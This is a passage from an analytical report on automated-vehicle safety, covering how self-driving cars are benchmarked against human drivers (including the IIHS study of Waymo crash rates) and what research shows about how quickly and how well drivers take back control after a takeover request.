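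Reed and colleagues interviewed six specialists, who wanted digital road rules to remove ambiguities for the machine but accepted that the rules might need some flexibility for safety. In *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* (2026), the UK industry body techUK supports the draft principles but also wants assessors to apply them flexibly and in context. Its members would benefit from leniency, but applying the principles literally would penalise some good driving.

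Counting violations also has a practical flaw. Reed and colleagues point out that a car won't record running a red light it failed to detect. The car's log therefore omits violations caused by silent failures, which are the ones a supervising driver most needs to catch.

### Which human driver?

Since no absolute standard works, most proposals compare the machine with a person. The average driver is the usual choice, but the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or texting. *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2021) describes a car that only matches the average crash rate as "somewhere between drunk and sober".

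Goodall calculated how often a "model" driver, one who is sober, rested, attentive and cautious, would crash. He used a US study that had recorded more than 3,500 volunteers over 30 million miles. Model driving accounted for about 18.7% of the driving but only 12.3% of the crashes. Drivers as a whole therefore crash about 1.5 times as often as model drivers, at 20.2 crashes per million miles compared with 13.5. Both rates include bumps too light to report.

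Almost all of this gain comes from attention. Removing only drunk driving lowers the rate from 20.2 to 20.1, while removing only distraction lowers it to 13.5. Drunk driving is rare in this sample, so the small drop is weak evidence of how dangerous it is. People with a child in the back seat crashed half as often as even the model driver, perhaps because they take more care or drive at safer times and places.

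Waymo uses a stricter reference driver called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". This is a computer model of how an ideal human driver would respond when a collision threatens. Its response time is measured from the moment another road user does something unexpected, and is shorter when the surprise is sudden than when the danger builds slowly. Waymo simulated fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017, and put the model in the role of the driver who has to react. The model avoided 62.5% of the collisions and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%. Waymo's software avoided 75% and reduced the risk by 93%.

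Waymo admits that no real person drives like NIEON, its reference driver, so beating it is impressive. But Waymo built the software, NIEON and the simulation, and the test cases were all crashes that humans had. Koopman likes NIEON as an upper limit on human performance because it ends the debate about which human driver to compare against. He objects, though, that being a good driver is different from not being a bad one, since a machine may react faster than any person and still make mistakes that hardly any person would. His examples are a Waymo car that failed to handle traffic cones correctly, without crashing, and an automated test truck that hit a safety barrier because of the way its software started up. A set of human crashes contains few situations like these.

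Legal standards for automated driving tend to be based on a competent human driver rather than a statistic. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". The United Nations body that harmonises vehicle rules adopted a regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation also requires a car to match or exceed a competent human driver (UN News, 2026).

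No one has fully defined a "competent and careful" driver. When the Department for Transport asked for evidence, respondents listed good habits, such as anticipating hazards and braking smoothly, but gave no clear definition. Members of the public in its workshops found the phrase somewhat ambiguous and liked it more once they understood that it meant better than average. The Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland had earlier offered three possible standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes a crash, and something safer than the average driver. Everyone who replied wanted automated cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about the rest.

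The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete standard for automated lane-keeping systems, which UN Regulation 157 covers. Its assessment would define the careful and competent driver as someone good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

British officials have chosen to test behaviour instead of setting a maximum crash rate. They reason that if each car behaves like a careful and competent driver, the whole fleet will be as safe as such drivers, and the roads will be safer overall. This reasoning is plausible but unproven. A car could behave well in every tested situation and still fail in one that nobody thought to include. Their draft excludes the moment when the car gives control back to a person, which the government plans to cover in other rules.

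Public expectations don't provide a clear number either. Nees (2019), in *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?*, found that most US drivers in an online sample thought they were safer than average and wanted self-driving cars to be safer than themselves. By Goodall's account, 81% rated themselves above the median driver, and most wanted a car that ranked between the 95th and 99th percentiles for safety. Many people never crash, so a car that had to match the safest 1% of drivers might never be allowed to crash.

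Goodall also describes a survey of 499 residents of Tianjin. Half of them would accept 0.20 deaths per 100 million miles from human drivers but only 0.028 from automated cars, about a seventh as many. The actual US rate was 1.13. The researchers had told respondents that US death rates were about a quarter of their true level, which may have lowered their answers. People may well want machines to be much safer than humans, but how much safer they say they want them to be depends on what they are told first.

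### Asking an expert

Reed and colleagues think the best framework for assessing safe driving comes from human judgement, such as a driving examiner's ability to recognise bad driving without a formula. They cite *Roadcraft*, the British police drivers' handbook, and "roadmanship", a concept from the research organisation RAND. But the instruction in *Roadcraft* to negotiate hazards "safely and smoothly", which a police driver understands, means almost nothing to a software engineer.

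Waymo's *Introducing Drivership* defines good driving as driving that meets society's expectations, including courtesy as well as safety. It distinguishes what people ought to do on the road from what they actually do, and from what they could do to make the roads work better. For example, people expect some drivers to be drunk but believe that all of them ought to be sober. This is a sensible way to organise the problem, but it makes the standard depend on social expectations, which differ between Naples and Oslo, so someone still has to decide whose expectations to use.

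Reed and colleagues suggest making expert judgement more objective by borrowing from commentary driving, in which trainees say aloud what they see and what they plan to do. The car would record what it perceived, what it decided and how it acted, and analysts could then compare its log with the driving of human experts. This would identify a car that got through a junction safely without detecting a cyclist, which a crash count would miss. The idea was only a proposal when they wrote, and they recommended research into whether developers could supply the data.

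But no panel of examiners can watch a car for long enough to catch rare dangerous errors. A car that makes one every 10,000 miles will look faultless on almost any test drive.

### Is Waymo safer than a human driver?

A comparison with the average driver is crude, but researchers can at least make it. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for IIHS, used crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and found that Waymo's driverless cars crashed 68% less often per mile than human drivers in the same areas. It is the most useful example because it explains the choices behind that figure.

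The analysis began with 1,692 reports that companies had sent to the federal regulator. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. The analysis then excluded incidents that happened off public roads, those with the automation switched off, and those that were not really crashes, such as a parking barrier touching a car. That left 736 crashes across several companies.

Most of these crashes were trivial. Companies had to report any contact, while human drivers fail to report more than half of their crashes to the police. To make the two comparable, the researchers read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, together 22% of the total. Of these 159 crashes, 64 involved Waymo cars with nobody in the driver's seat.

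Waymo was the only company that published its driverless mileage, about 50 million miles, so the 64 crashes give a rate of 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same four areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, not counting motorways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not use at the time. Waymo's rate was therefore 0.32 times the human rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.25 to 0.40.

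That interval reflects chance, not judgement. The judgement about which crashes to count has a far larger effect:

| Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |
| "Yes" and "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| All driverless crashes | 372 | Up to 7.4 | Up to 83% higher |

The bottom row is unfair to Waymo, because Waymo's figure includes scrapes that the human figure leaves out. Waymo's figure is also a maximum, since some of the 372 may have happened outside the four areas. But the row shows that the same cars on the same roads can look much safer or much more dangerous than people, depending on what counts as a crash.

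Teoh and colleagues checked their judgement against notes of police involvement in the reports. They found such notes for 68% of the "yes" crashes, 42% of the "maybes" and 16% of the rest, which suggests they sorted the crashes sensibly. They also concluded that they had probably counted too many. The percentages don't clearly support this, because they imply police involvement in about 180 of the 736 crashes, slightly more than the 159 that the researchers counted. But police may turn up for a stranded robotaxi when they wouldn't for an ordinary car.

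The result also varied from city to city:

| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

Austin had only two crashes, too few to tell us much about the rate there. San Francisco had 25, so Waymo's true crash rate there could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 58% below the human rate. That comparison may also be biased against Waymo, since its cars stayed mostly within the city while the human figure covers Oakland and other surrounding areas. In Phoenix, the bias may favor Waymo, because Arizona drivers have to report damage above $300, compared with $1,000 in California and Texas, and the lower threshold tends to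 raise the human rate.

Averaging over the cities distorts the comparison only a little. Waymo drove a third of its miles in San Francisco, where human drivers crash least, while human drivers drove only an eighth of theirs there. If human drivers had split their miles between the cities as Waymo did, their rate would have been 3.84, and Waymo's would still be 67% lower.

Changing the reference driver matters much more. The human figures include impaired and distracted drivers. If Goodall's ratio of 1.5 applied here, a model driver would have about 2.7 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 68% to about 53%. In San Francisco, the model driver's rate would be 1.6, almost the same as Waymo's 1.56. This calculation is rough because Goodall's ratio comes from a national sample that includes very minor bumps. Still, Waymo may be safer than San Francisco's current drivers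 without being clearly safer than a model driver there.

Waymo's injury figures look even better, at 81% fewer injury crashes per mile, partly because 31 of the 64 cars had nobody in them. Putting fewer people at risk is a benefit, unless empty robotaxis add traffic, but it isn't evidence of better driving. The absence of deaths in the reported crashes is weak evidence too, because at the human rate, 50 million miles would produce only about one fatal crash.

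Crash types give a better idea of how the cars drive. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, though this figure is based on two crashes. Other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars perhaps 40% less often, but the interval around that estimate just includes no difference. Blame is harder to assign. In all companies' 53 reportable front-to-rear crashes, the automated car hit the vehicle ahead in only three, yet the researchers thought it was, or might have been, the main contributor in seven. In at least four of those seven, the automated car did not hit the vehicle ahead, so a standard based on who hit whom would have cleared it.

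In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, concludes that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". That is a fair conclusion, because the evidence that they crash less often than the average driver in Phoenix and Los Angeles is convincing, but the exact percentage depends on choices that reasonable people could make differently. The result also does not cover other companies' cars, or cars that a driver has to supervise.

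### Comparison without perfection

The best reply to the no-benchmark argument is that we can tell which of two drivers is better without comparing them to a perfect one, just as athletes can compare their times for a mile without knowing the fastest time possible. The Waymo study supports this reply.

Some errors are also clear whatever standard applies. A car that hits a stationary vehicle at more than 70 mph, as the Fords did in San Antonio and Philadelphia, fails on safety and gains nothing worthwhile in progress, law or courtesy, so no sensible weighting of these aims would excuse it. The argument that there is no benchmark shows that perfect driving is undefined, but not that all driving is equally good. It is strongest for choices between two acceptable actions, such as whether to let the van in, and those choices seldom kill people.

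Waiting for perfection also has a drawback. In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND argued for releasing automated cars once they were modestly safer than human drivers, rather than only when they were nearly perfect. Koopman and Widen (2024), who criticise the idea, write in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* that the RAND report popularised a threshold of 10% better than human drivers.

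Suppose human drivers kill 1,000 people a year in some country, and automated cars could take over a tenth of the driving. If the cars are 10% safer than human drivers, they save 10 lives a year. If the country instead waits ten years for cars that are 90% safer, 100 people will die whom the earlier cars would have saved. The better cars would then save 90 lives a year whether or not the country had used the earlier ones.

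The calculation depends on how early release affects later progress. If experience on the road brings the better cars forward by two years, early release saves another 160 lives. If a terrible crash turns the public against the technology and delays the better cars by two years, with no automated cars in the meantime, the delay leads to 180 additional deaths, more than the number of lives the early cars saved. This is a real danger, since Teoh and colleagues note that one crash was enough to end Uber's driverless programme and another to end Cruise's. Early release is also hard to justify if the cars are still worse than people, because it puts current road users at risk to benefit future ones.

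Koopman and Widen accept that automated cars should do at least as well as human drivers overall, but they argue that this is not enough, partly because the overall figure is hard to get right. In Pennsylvania, for example, the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest. They also warn of a "risk subsidy", in which better emergency braking hides the harm that automation does. This could happen when Tesla's cars are compared with all cars on US roads.

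Their other objection is that an average doesn't show who gets hurt. They imagine a technology that halves road deaths but whose only victims are children getting on and off school buses, which few people would accept. The Waymo figures have a mild version of this problem. Crashes fell by 68% overall, but the rate of crashes with cyclists was 1.19 times the human rate. Since this comes from three crashes, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.38 to 3.69. Waymo may still be safer than human drivers for cyclists, but the overall reduction doesn't establish that.

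An automated fleet's past average may also be a poor guide to its performance next month. Human drivers make mistakes more or less separately, whereas thousands of automated cars can receive the same faulty software update overnight or encounter the same power cut that knocks out traffic lights.

These are good reasons to look at several measures instead of one, but not to stop comparing. They also apply to human drivers, because if an average hides the victims of automation, it hides the victims of ordinary driving too. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the head of the Governors Highway Safety Association complains that people expect automated cars to be "flawless" while quietly accepting how many people human drivers kill.

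### Errors, rescues and requests for help

Because there is no single standard of perfect driving, the machine's reliability has no single value. Suppose a car covers 10,000 miles, and its driver steps in 100 times. Experts who review the recordings decide that the car would otherwise have crashed in 2 cases, broken the law without crashing in 10, and merely annoyed someone in 28. In the other 60, nothing was wrong. If only crashes count as errors, the car makes one every 5,000 miles. If violations count too, it makes one every 833 miles, and if annoyances are also included, one every 250 miles. The laboratory reliability threshold of 0.70 for decision aids avoids this problem only because the experimenter knows the right answer to every trial.

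The supervision formula, f × m + h, works without a standard of perfect driving because it counts only situations in which the machine would have crashed. Someone still has to judge which situations those were.

A driver's intervention therefore doesn't prove a machine error. By Goodall's figures, safety drivers testing automated cars in California made 159,840 unplanned takeovers in about 3.7 million miles, or one every 23 miles. The cars would surely not have crashed that often without them. These drivers were trained to anticipate trouble, and a good safety driver steps in well before it is certain. An ordinary owner may also brake because they prefer a bigger gap than the car leaves. The specialists whom Reed and colleagues interviewed considered counts of such takeovers insufficient for a realistic assessment of safety. An uneventful trip also doesn't prove that the machine made no errors,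 because any errors may have had no consequences.

When a car should request a takeover is also a judgement. At roadworks, for example, the risk that the car will mishandle them has to be weighed against the risk that the driver will mishandle the takeover. Suppose the car has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting the stretch dangerously wrong. If a driver who has been watching the road would get it wrong 1 time in 5,000, the car should request a takeover. If a driver who has been reading e-mail would get it wrong 1 time in 200, a request makes the trip more dangerous, unless it can come much earlier. The same car should therefore behave differently with different drivers, even in the same place. Needless requests also have the usual drawbacks of false alarms.

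The draft British principles require a self-driving car to recognise its limits and to have a strategy for when it might exceed them, as National Law Review reports. They don't give a number for how likely the car must be to exceed its limits before it acts.

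## How quickly and how well do drivers take back control?

Whether a takeover request makes a trip safer depends partly on the time budget, the time between the request and the driver's deadline to act. At 120 km/h, a car covers 100 metres in three seconds, and a driver who is slow to look up can use most of a short time budget before acting.

### What the driver has to do

Suppose our driver is answering an e-mail when the car requests a takeover before the roadworks. The driver has to notice the signal, look up, put the phone down, and get both hands on the wheel and a foot over the pedals. The driver must then work out which lane is closing and where the van is, and decide whether to slow down or change lanes. Even after that, the driver may need to steady the car, because someone who has not steered for an hour can easily turn the wheel too far or brake too hard.

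These stages overlap, since a driver can reach for the wheel while still looking for the cones. In *Driver Response to Take-Over Requests in Real Traffic* (2023), Pipkorn, Tivesten and colleagues gave takeover requests to thirty drivers and found that both the timing and the order of their actions varied.

Some studies record when the driver first touches the wheel. This is easy to detect, but the driver may not have seen the hazard yet. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that hands on the wheel and eyes on the road are both weak signs of a safe takeover. Volvo's test-track experiment supports this, since drivers looked straight at an obstacle and still hit it.

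The most common measure is takeover time, which runs from the takeover request to the driver's first deliberate steering, braking or press of a button. If there is no request, it starts when the hazard appears. It leaves out the time the driver needs after that first action to steady the car. Schwarz cites data suggesting that drivers may need about 15 seconds to regain control from a highly automated car and up to 40 seconds to steady it completely, in which time a car at 120 km/h travels more than a kilometre.

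Researchers therefore also need to measure how well people take over, for example how hard they brake or how close they come to the hazard, but not all of them do. *Towards Standardized Metrics for Measuring Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) examined 107 papers for a review and excluded 21 because they had no objective measure of takeover quality.

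Sun and colleagues tried to predict how well drivers take back control during the first seconds after a handover. Their model uses the driver's steering and pedal inputs to estimate how accurately the driver perceives other vehicles, how strongly the driver reacts to approaching ones, and how long each action is delayed. They tested it with 41 people, using a real vehicle linked to simulated traffic. The model detected more of the hazardous takeovers, and detected them earlier, than versions that did not adapt to the driver. This is useful evidence that dangerous takeovers can be predicted, but the study did not test whether a car that acted on the predictions would crash less often.

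### Five seconds or seven?

Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?*, tested two warning times on 32 BMW employees in a moving simulator. The automation drove at 120 km/h on a three-lane motorway while the participants did a visual task on a tablet or a screen in the centre console. After about 14 minutes, the vehicle ahead swerved, revealing a crash blocking the lane, and the car issued a takeover request. Half the participants had five seconds before they would reach the crash, and half had seven. Another 17 people met the same crash while driving manually, with no warning tone.

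The researchers excluded some participants for reasons such as noticing the crash early or feeling sick, which left 28 drivers with automation and 13 without. The last two rows of the table give the average of each driver's hardest braking or swerving.

| | 5 seconds | 7 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| First braking, after automation | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| First steering, after automation | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
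| Peak acceleration, after automation | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| Peak acceleration, manual driving | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

Drivers given seven seconds' warning braked about a second later than those given five, so they used roughly half of the extra time to decide and kept the other half for the manoeuvre. A driver who brakes 2.06 seconds into a five-second warning has 98 metres left and must slow at 5.7 m/s² to stop in time. A driver who brakes 3.10 seconds into a seven-second warning reacts later but is in less danger, because he or she has 130 metres left and needs to slow at only 4.3 m/s².

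Some drivers with the shorter warning stopped when they didn't need to or swerved onto the hard shoulder. In both groups, most drivers who changed lanes didn't look over their shoulder first. The middle lane was empty, so not looking did no harm, but on a busy motorway it could have caused a second crash.

The experiment is better evidence that distracted drivers brake or swerve hard when they take over than that a seven-second warning is safer than a five-second one. After automation, people braked or swerved two to three times as hard as people who had been driving all along. The difference in acceleration between the two warning times could easily be due to chance. The manual groups were also small, with only five and eight people.

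Other studies support longer warnings, including *It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses* (Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza, 2022). *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier review of 11 studies, which found that longer time budgets led to slower but better takeovers. That review concluded that less than seven seconds was too short for a fully distracted driver. Another review, of 17 studies, concluded that ten seconds was adequate.

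Zhang and colleagues explain the slower responses by distinguishing how fast drivers can act from how fast they want to. With time to spare, people check their mirrors and adjust their seating position before taking the wheel. In one experiment with a 60-second countdown, drivers took 19.8 seconds on average. A long takeover time can therefore mean that the driver was being careful, while a very short one may mean that the driver braked before understanding the scene.

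### When there is no emergency

Most takeovers from a Level 3 car should be routine, such as leaving the motorway at a planned exit. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied routine takeovers in a simulator, with no hazard ahead. The 26 drivers either monitored the automation or read a newspaper until the car asked them to resume control. At 70 mph (113 km/h), they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to do so, and their responses were slower and more variable when they had been reading. Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, report that drivers typically take 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer without time pressure than with it, depending on what they had been doing.

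These times show how long people take when they can choose when to take over, not how long they would need in an emergency. The requests also came only 30 to 45 seconds after the previous change of control, so the drivers had plenty of practice and knew another request was coming. Someone who has been reading for an hour may take longer.

### What slows drivers down

The broadest evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. The studies produced 520 average takeover times, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. The table shows what happened when researchers changed one condition within a study.

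| Change | Average effect on takeover time |
|---|---|
| A longer time budget | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed, compared with staying alert | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic, compared with none | +0.49 s |
| A visual task without a handheld device | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |

At 120 km/h, a driver using a handheld device travels about 44 metres further before taking back control. Part of the delay is physical, because moving the arms from the device to the wheel can take longer than noticing and understanding the request. Zhang and colleagues recommend banning handheld tasks wherever a takeover could be urgent, and suggest that a fixed or head-up display may be safer.

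Drivers were one second faster on their second takeover than on their first. Because 92 of the 129 studies put the same people through several experimental conditions, this suggests that many published averages are too optimistic. An owner may get their first urgent request to take over months after buying the car, without any practice.

The evidence is mixed on whether traffic slows takeovers. The half-second delay in the table comes from at most five studies, but an additional statistical model of all 520 averages also showed slower takeovers when drivers had to consider other vehicles. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, found that takeover time fell as traffic increased. Both effects are plausible because nearby vehicles give the driver more to check but also a reason to hurry, and hurrying does not necessarily make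 the takeover better.

Age had no consistent effect on takeover time, even in studies that compared people in their twenties with people of about 70. Older drivers may compensate by becoming less absorbed in other tasks or by taking over promptly when they don't have to. *Modeling take-over performance in level 3 conditionally automated vehicles* (2018) found that age had only a small effect in 753 simulated takeovers. Time budget, traffic density and practice mattered much more. The study's models also accurately predicted takeover time and crash probability in 729 takeovers from other experiments.

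Talking or thinking hard seems to affect takeovers less than looking at or holding something. In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) had people in a simulator respond to a pedestrian or a crash ahead while doing nothing else, having a conversation or holding information in memory. They measured driving, heart activity, skin responses and brain activity. The type of hazard had the largest effect on how people took over. Pedestrians led to longer and more variable manoeuvres, though a longer manoeuvre may be the right one around a pedestrian. The conversation and memory tasks had smaller effects on vehicle control. Neither task involved holding or looking at a phone, so the study gives no reason to think that texting is harmless.

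### When the car gives no warning

In a silent failure, the driver must first notice that something is wrong, which can take any length of time. Zhang and colleagues found that a takeover request shortened responses by 0.58 seconds on average compared with no request. This probably understates the value of a request, because without one the researchers could time only drivers who reacted to a visible event, and the averages leave out drivers who never reacted.

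The same problem makes partial automation look better than it is. In the statistical model, a typical takeover took 1.62 seconds at Level 2 and 2.15 seconds at Level 3. Level 2 drivers are supposed to be watching already, and experimenters usually gave them fewer other tasks. The comparison shows that watching helps, but not how many Level 2 drivers will be watching when a real failure comes, after their attention has had weeks to fade.

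In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 clips of 364 drivers taking over from Level 2 systems in ordinary driving. They analysed 6,206 in which the car was keeping its lane or following another vehicle, excluding planned turns, lane changes and stops at traffic lights. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the automation disengaged, though typically by less than a tenth of a second.

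The danger often peaked after drivers took control. Wang and Zhou measured time to collision, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed. In 78.5% of the 2,031 cases where the car was still closing on that vehicle when the automation disengaged, time to collision fell lower in the next five seconds than in the previous five. When drivers braked, average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

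This partly reflects the arithmetic of braking. If s is the gap and c the closing speed, time to collision starts to rise only when the driver slows, relative to the vehicle ahead, by more than:

c²/s

At a closing speed of 10 m/s and a gap of 40 metres, a driver must brake at 2.5 m/s² to stop time to collision from falling. Steady braking at half that rate would just prevent a collision, so time to collision can keep falling even when the driver is already braking hard enough. The figures show that a car may still need help from its emergency brake after a takeover, but not that 78.5% of these drivers responded badly.

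The recordings also include only failures that somebody caught or tried to catch, so they cannot show how often drivers missed a machine error altogether. Wang and Zhou could not measure how long drivers took to notice a problem either, because there was no takeover request to time from.

### From the simulator to the road

Only 5 of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues combined used a real car. People in a simulator know they can't be hurt, which may make them slower to react. They may also expect something to go wrong, which would make them faster.

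*Transition to Manual* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017) compared unhurried takeovers in a simulator with takeovers in a Tesla on two British motorways. The 26 simulator drivers took a median of 4.56 seconds and at most 25.75 seconds, while the 12 Tesla drivers took a median of 3.08 seconds and at most 15.41 seconds. The simulator times cover the same range as those in Eriksson and Stanton's paper, so the two papers probably share data and shouldn't count as independent evidence.

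The Tesla drivers were 1.5 seconds faster than the simulator drivers, but this difference can't be attributed to real driving alone. Simulator drivers had to press a button on a central screen, whereas Tesla drivers could brake, steer or push a stalk. The Tesla drivers had also had extra training and sat next to a safety driver who was ready to prompt them.

The researchers sorted the simulator times and the road times from shortest to longest, then found a strong correlation between them. Almost any two sorted lists will correlate strongly. The result shows that the two distributions have a similar shape, but it doesn't show that a person who is slow in a simulator will also be slow on the road.

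In the real-traffic study by Pipkorn, Tivesten and colleagues, all participants switched off the automation within ten seconds of the request. Where they were looking when the request came mattered more than how many requests they had already received. The ten-second result is encouraging, but even if none of 30 drivers is late, up to about 10% of all drivers could still be late, at the 95% confidence level.

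### How many drivers would be late?

A designer who sets the time budget at the average takeover time will leave many drivers with too little time. Takeover times have a long tail of slow responses, and the average is a poor guide to these slower drivers, who are the most likely to crash. In the University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), Stanton says that designers have to accommodate the full range of response times, not just the mean or median.

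The published figures allow a rough estimate of who would be late. In the 14 studies that gave Zhang and colleagues both a mean and a median, the mean was about 1.123 times the median, because slow drivers pull it up. Response times often follow a log-normal distribution, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. In such a distribution:

mean / median = e^(σ²/2)

Here, σ is the standard deviation of the logarithms, and a ratio of 1.123 gives a σ of about 0.48. With a mean of 2.72 seconds, the median is 2.42 seconds, and about 40% of drivers take longer than the mean. The last two columns of the table come from fitting the same kind of curve to the medians and interquartile ranges of the times in *Transition to Manual*. They show the estimated share of takeovers that have not started by each time.

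| Time since request | Average of 129 studies | Unhurried, simulator | Unhurried, Tesla |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 33% | 94% | 54% |
| 5 s | 7% | 36% | 4% |
| 7 s | 1.4% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 10 s | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.001% |

Many of the unhurried drivers could have acted sooner, so the last two columns overstate how many would be late in an emergency. But drivers must also brake early enough to stop. At 120 km/h, a driver who brakes at 8 m/s² must begin about 2.1 seconds before the car would reach the obstacle. With a seven-second time budget, the driver has about 4.9 seconds to start braking, and by the estimate in the first column, about 7% would start too late.

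The smallest percentages are the least reliable. The Tesla experiment allowed for about 12 takeovers per driver, or 140 in total, and one took 15.41 seconds. The fitted curve predicts a time that long only once in hundreds of millions of takeovers, so the real distribution clearly has more very slow responses than the curve. Zhang and colleagues warn that their data can't establish a safe time budget, because crashes may come from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep.

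Adding a fixed margin to the average takeover time doesn't solve this either. Conditions that raise the average also tend to widen the spread, with a correlation of 0.82 between the mean and the standard deviation. A margin that works for alert drivers may therefore be too small for drivers holding a phone. Even if only 0.2% of takeovers were late, a carmaker whose customers received 10,000 requests a day would have 20 late takeovers a day.

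Very little of this evidence covers sleeping drivers. The extra 1.19 seconds in the studies of closed eyes comes from at most five experiments, in which drivers closed their eyes because a researcher told them to, not because they fell asleep. A driver who wakes suddenly may also need time to become fully alert. Zhang and colleagues could not include drowsiness in their analysis because too many studies did not record it.

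They also recommend testing people over 80, since the studies of age compared groups with average ages up to about 70. The lack of research on inexperienced drivers may be a larger gap. Both groups in *Transition to Manual* had at least a year of driving experience, and the simulator group averaged more than ten years. A newly qualified driver who has mostly supervised automation might reach the wheel as quickly as these drivers but steer around the cones much worse.

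## How should a car hand control back?

A carmaker has to decide when the car should ask the driver to take over, what it should tell the driver, how it should pass over the steering and brakes, and what it should do if the driver doesn't respond. The last decision affects all the others. The car can give a slow driver more time if it can stop safely by itself, but otherwise the driver has to respond before the car reaches the hazard.

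### When to ask

A car can't ask for help with a hazard until it knows about it, so the range of its sensors limits the time budget. Suppose the sensors detect a blocked lane at distance D while the car is travelling at speed v, and it can brake at b. The time left before somebody has to start braking is:

time for the driver = D/v − v/(2b)

The first term is the time the car would take to reach the blockage at constant speed. The second term accounts for braking, because the car needs the last v²/(2b) metres to stop.

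At 120 km/h, a car that detects the cones 130 metres away would reach them in 3.9 seconds. If it brakes at 5 m/s², it needs 111 metres to stop, which leaves the driver just under 0.6 seconds to take over. Braking at 8 m/s² leaves only 1.8 seconds, and the average takeover in the research took 2.72 seconds.

The figure of 130 metres is the minimum detection range for this speed in the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023). The regulation covers automated lane-keeping systems, a form of conditional automation for motorways and similar roads at up to 130 km/h. Its minimum ranges leave the driver very little time at other speeds too:

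| Maximum speed | Minimum detection range | Time to reach the obstacle | Left for the driver, braking at 5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 46 m | 2.8 s | 1.1 s |
| 100 km/h | 90 m | 3.2 s | 0.5 s |
| 130 km/h | 150 m | 4.2 s | 0.5 s |

These ranges make sense only because the regulation doesn't count on the driver in an emergency. The car must be able to stop by itself behind a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane, and it must keep driving while it waits for the driver to respond to a takeover request. At roadworks, the car has to avoid hitting the cones by itself and needs the driver only to get past them. Ford's cruise control would fail the stopping requirement because it did not slow for stationary vehicles when the car was travelling above 65 mph, but it was part of a Level 2 system, to which the regulation does not apply.

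An unhurried handover needs much more notice. To give the driver ten seconds at 120 km/h and still stop in time by braking at 5 m/s², the car needs warning of the cones 444 metres ahead. A map or a message about the roadworks might provide it. Otherwise, the car has to drive more slowly. With sensors that reach 130 metres, it could give the driver five seconds only by keeping to about 68 km/h.

A car that asks earlier also has less information. At 444 metres, it may know that there are roadworks but not which lane is closed, so some of its requests will turn out to be needless. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) warn in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* that drivers may see a request that comes far too early as a false alarm and become less attentive. There is no agreed threshold for asking, so each carmaker has to decide how many needless requests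 to accept to avoid a late one.

One compromise is for the car to tell the driver first to get ready and later to take over. The driver can then look up without having to act on uncertain information. But the gap between the two signals can be too long. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment in which a seven-second gap worked well and satisfied drivers, but with a nine-second gap drivers paid more attention to what they had been doing before.

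### A time budget for each driver

A fixed time budget gives the same number of seconds to a driver who is watching the road and one who is absorbed in an e-mail. Mercedes, for example, has allowed ten seconds. Liang and colleagues propose that the car should instead predict how long the driver will need and add a margin for the manoeuvre itself:

time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

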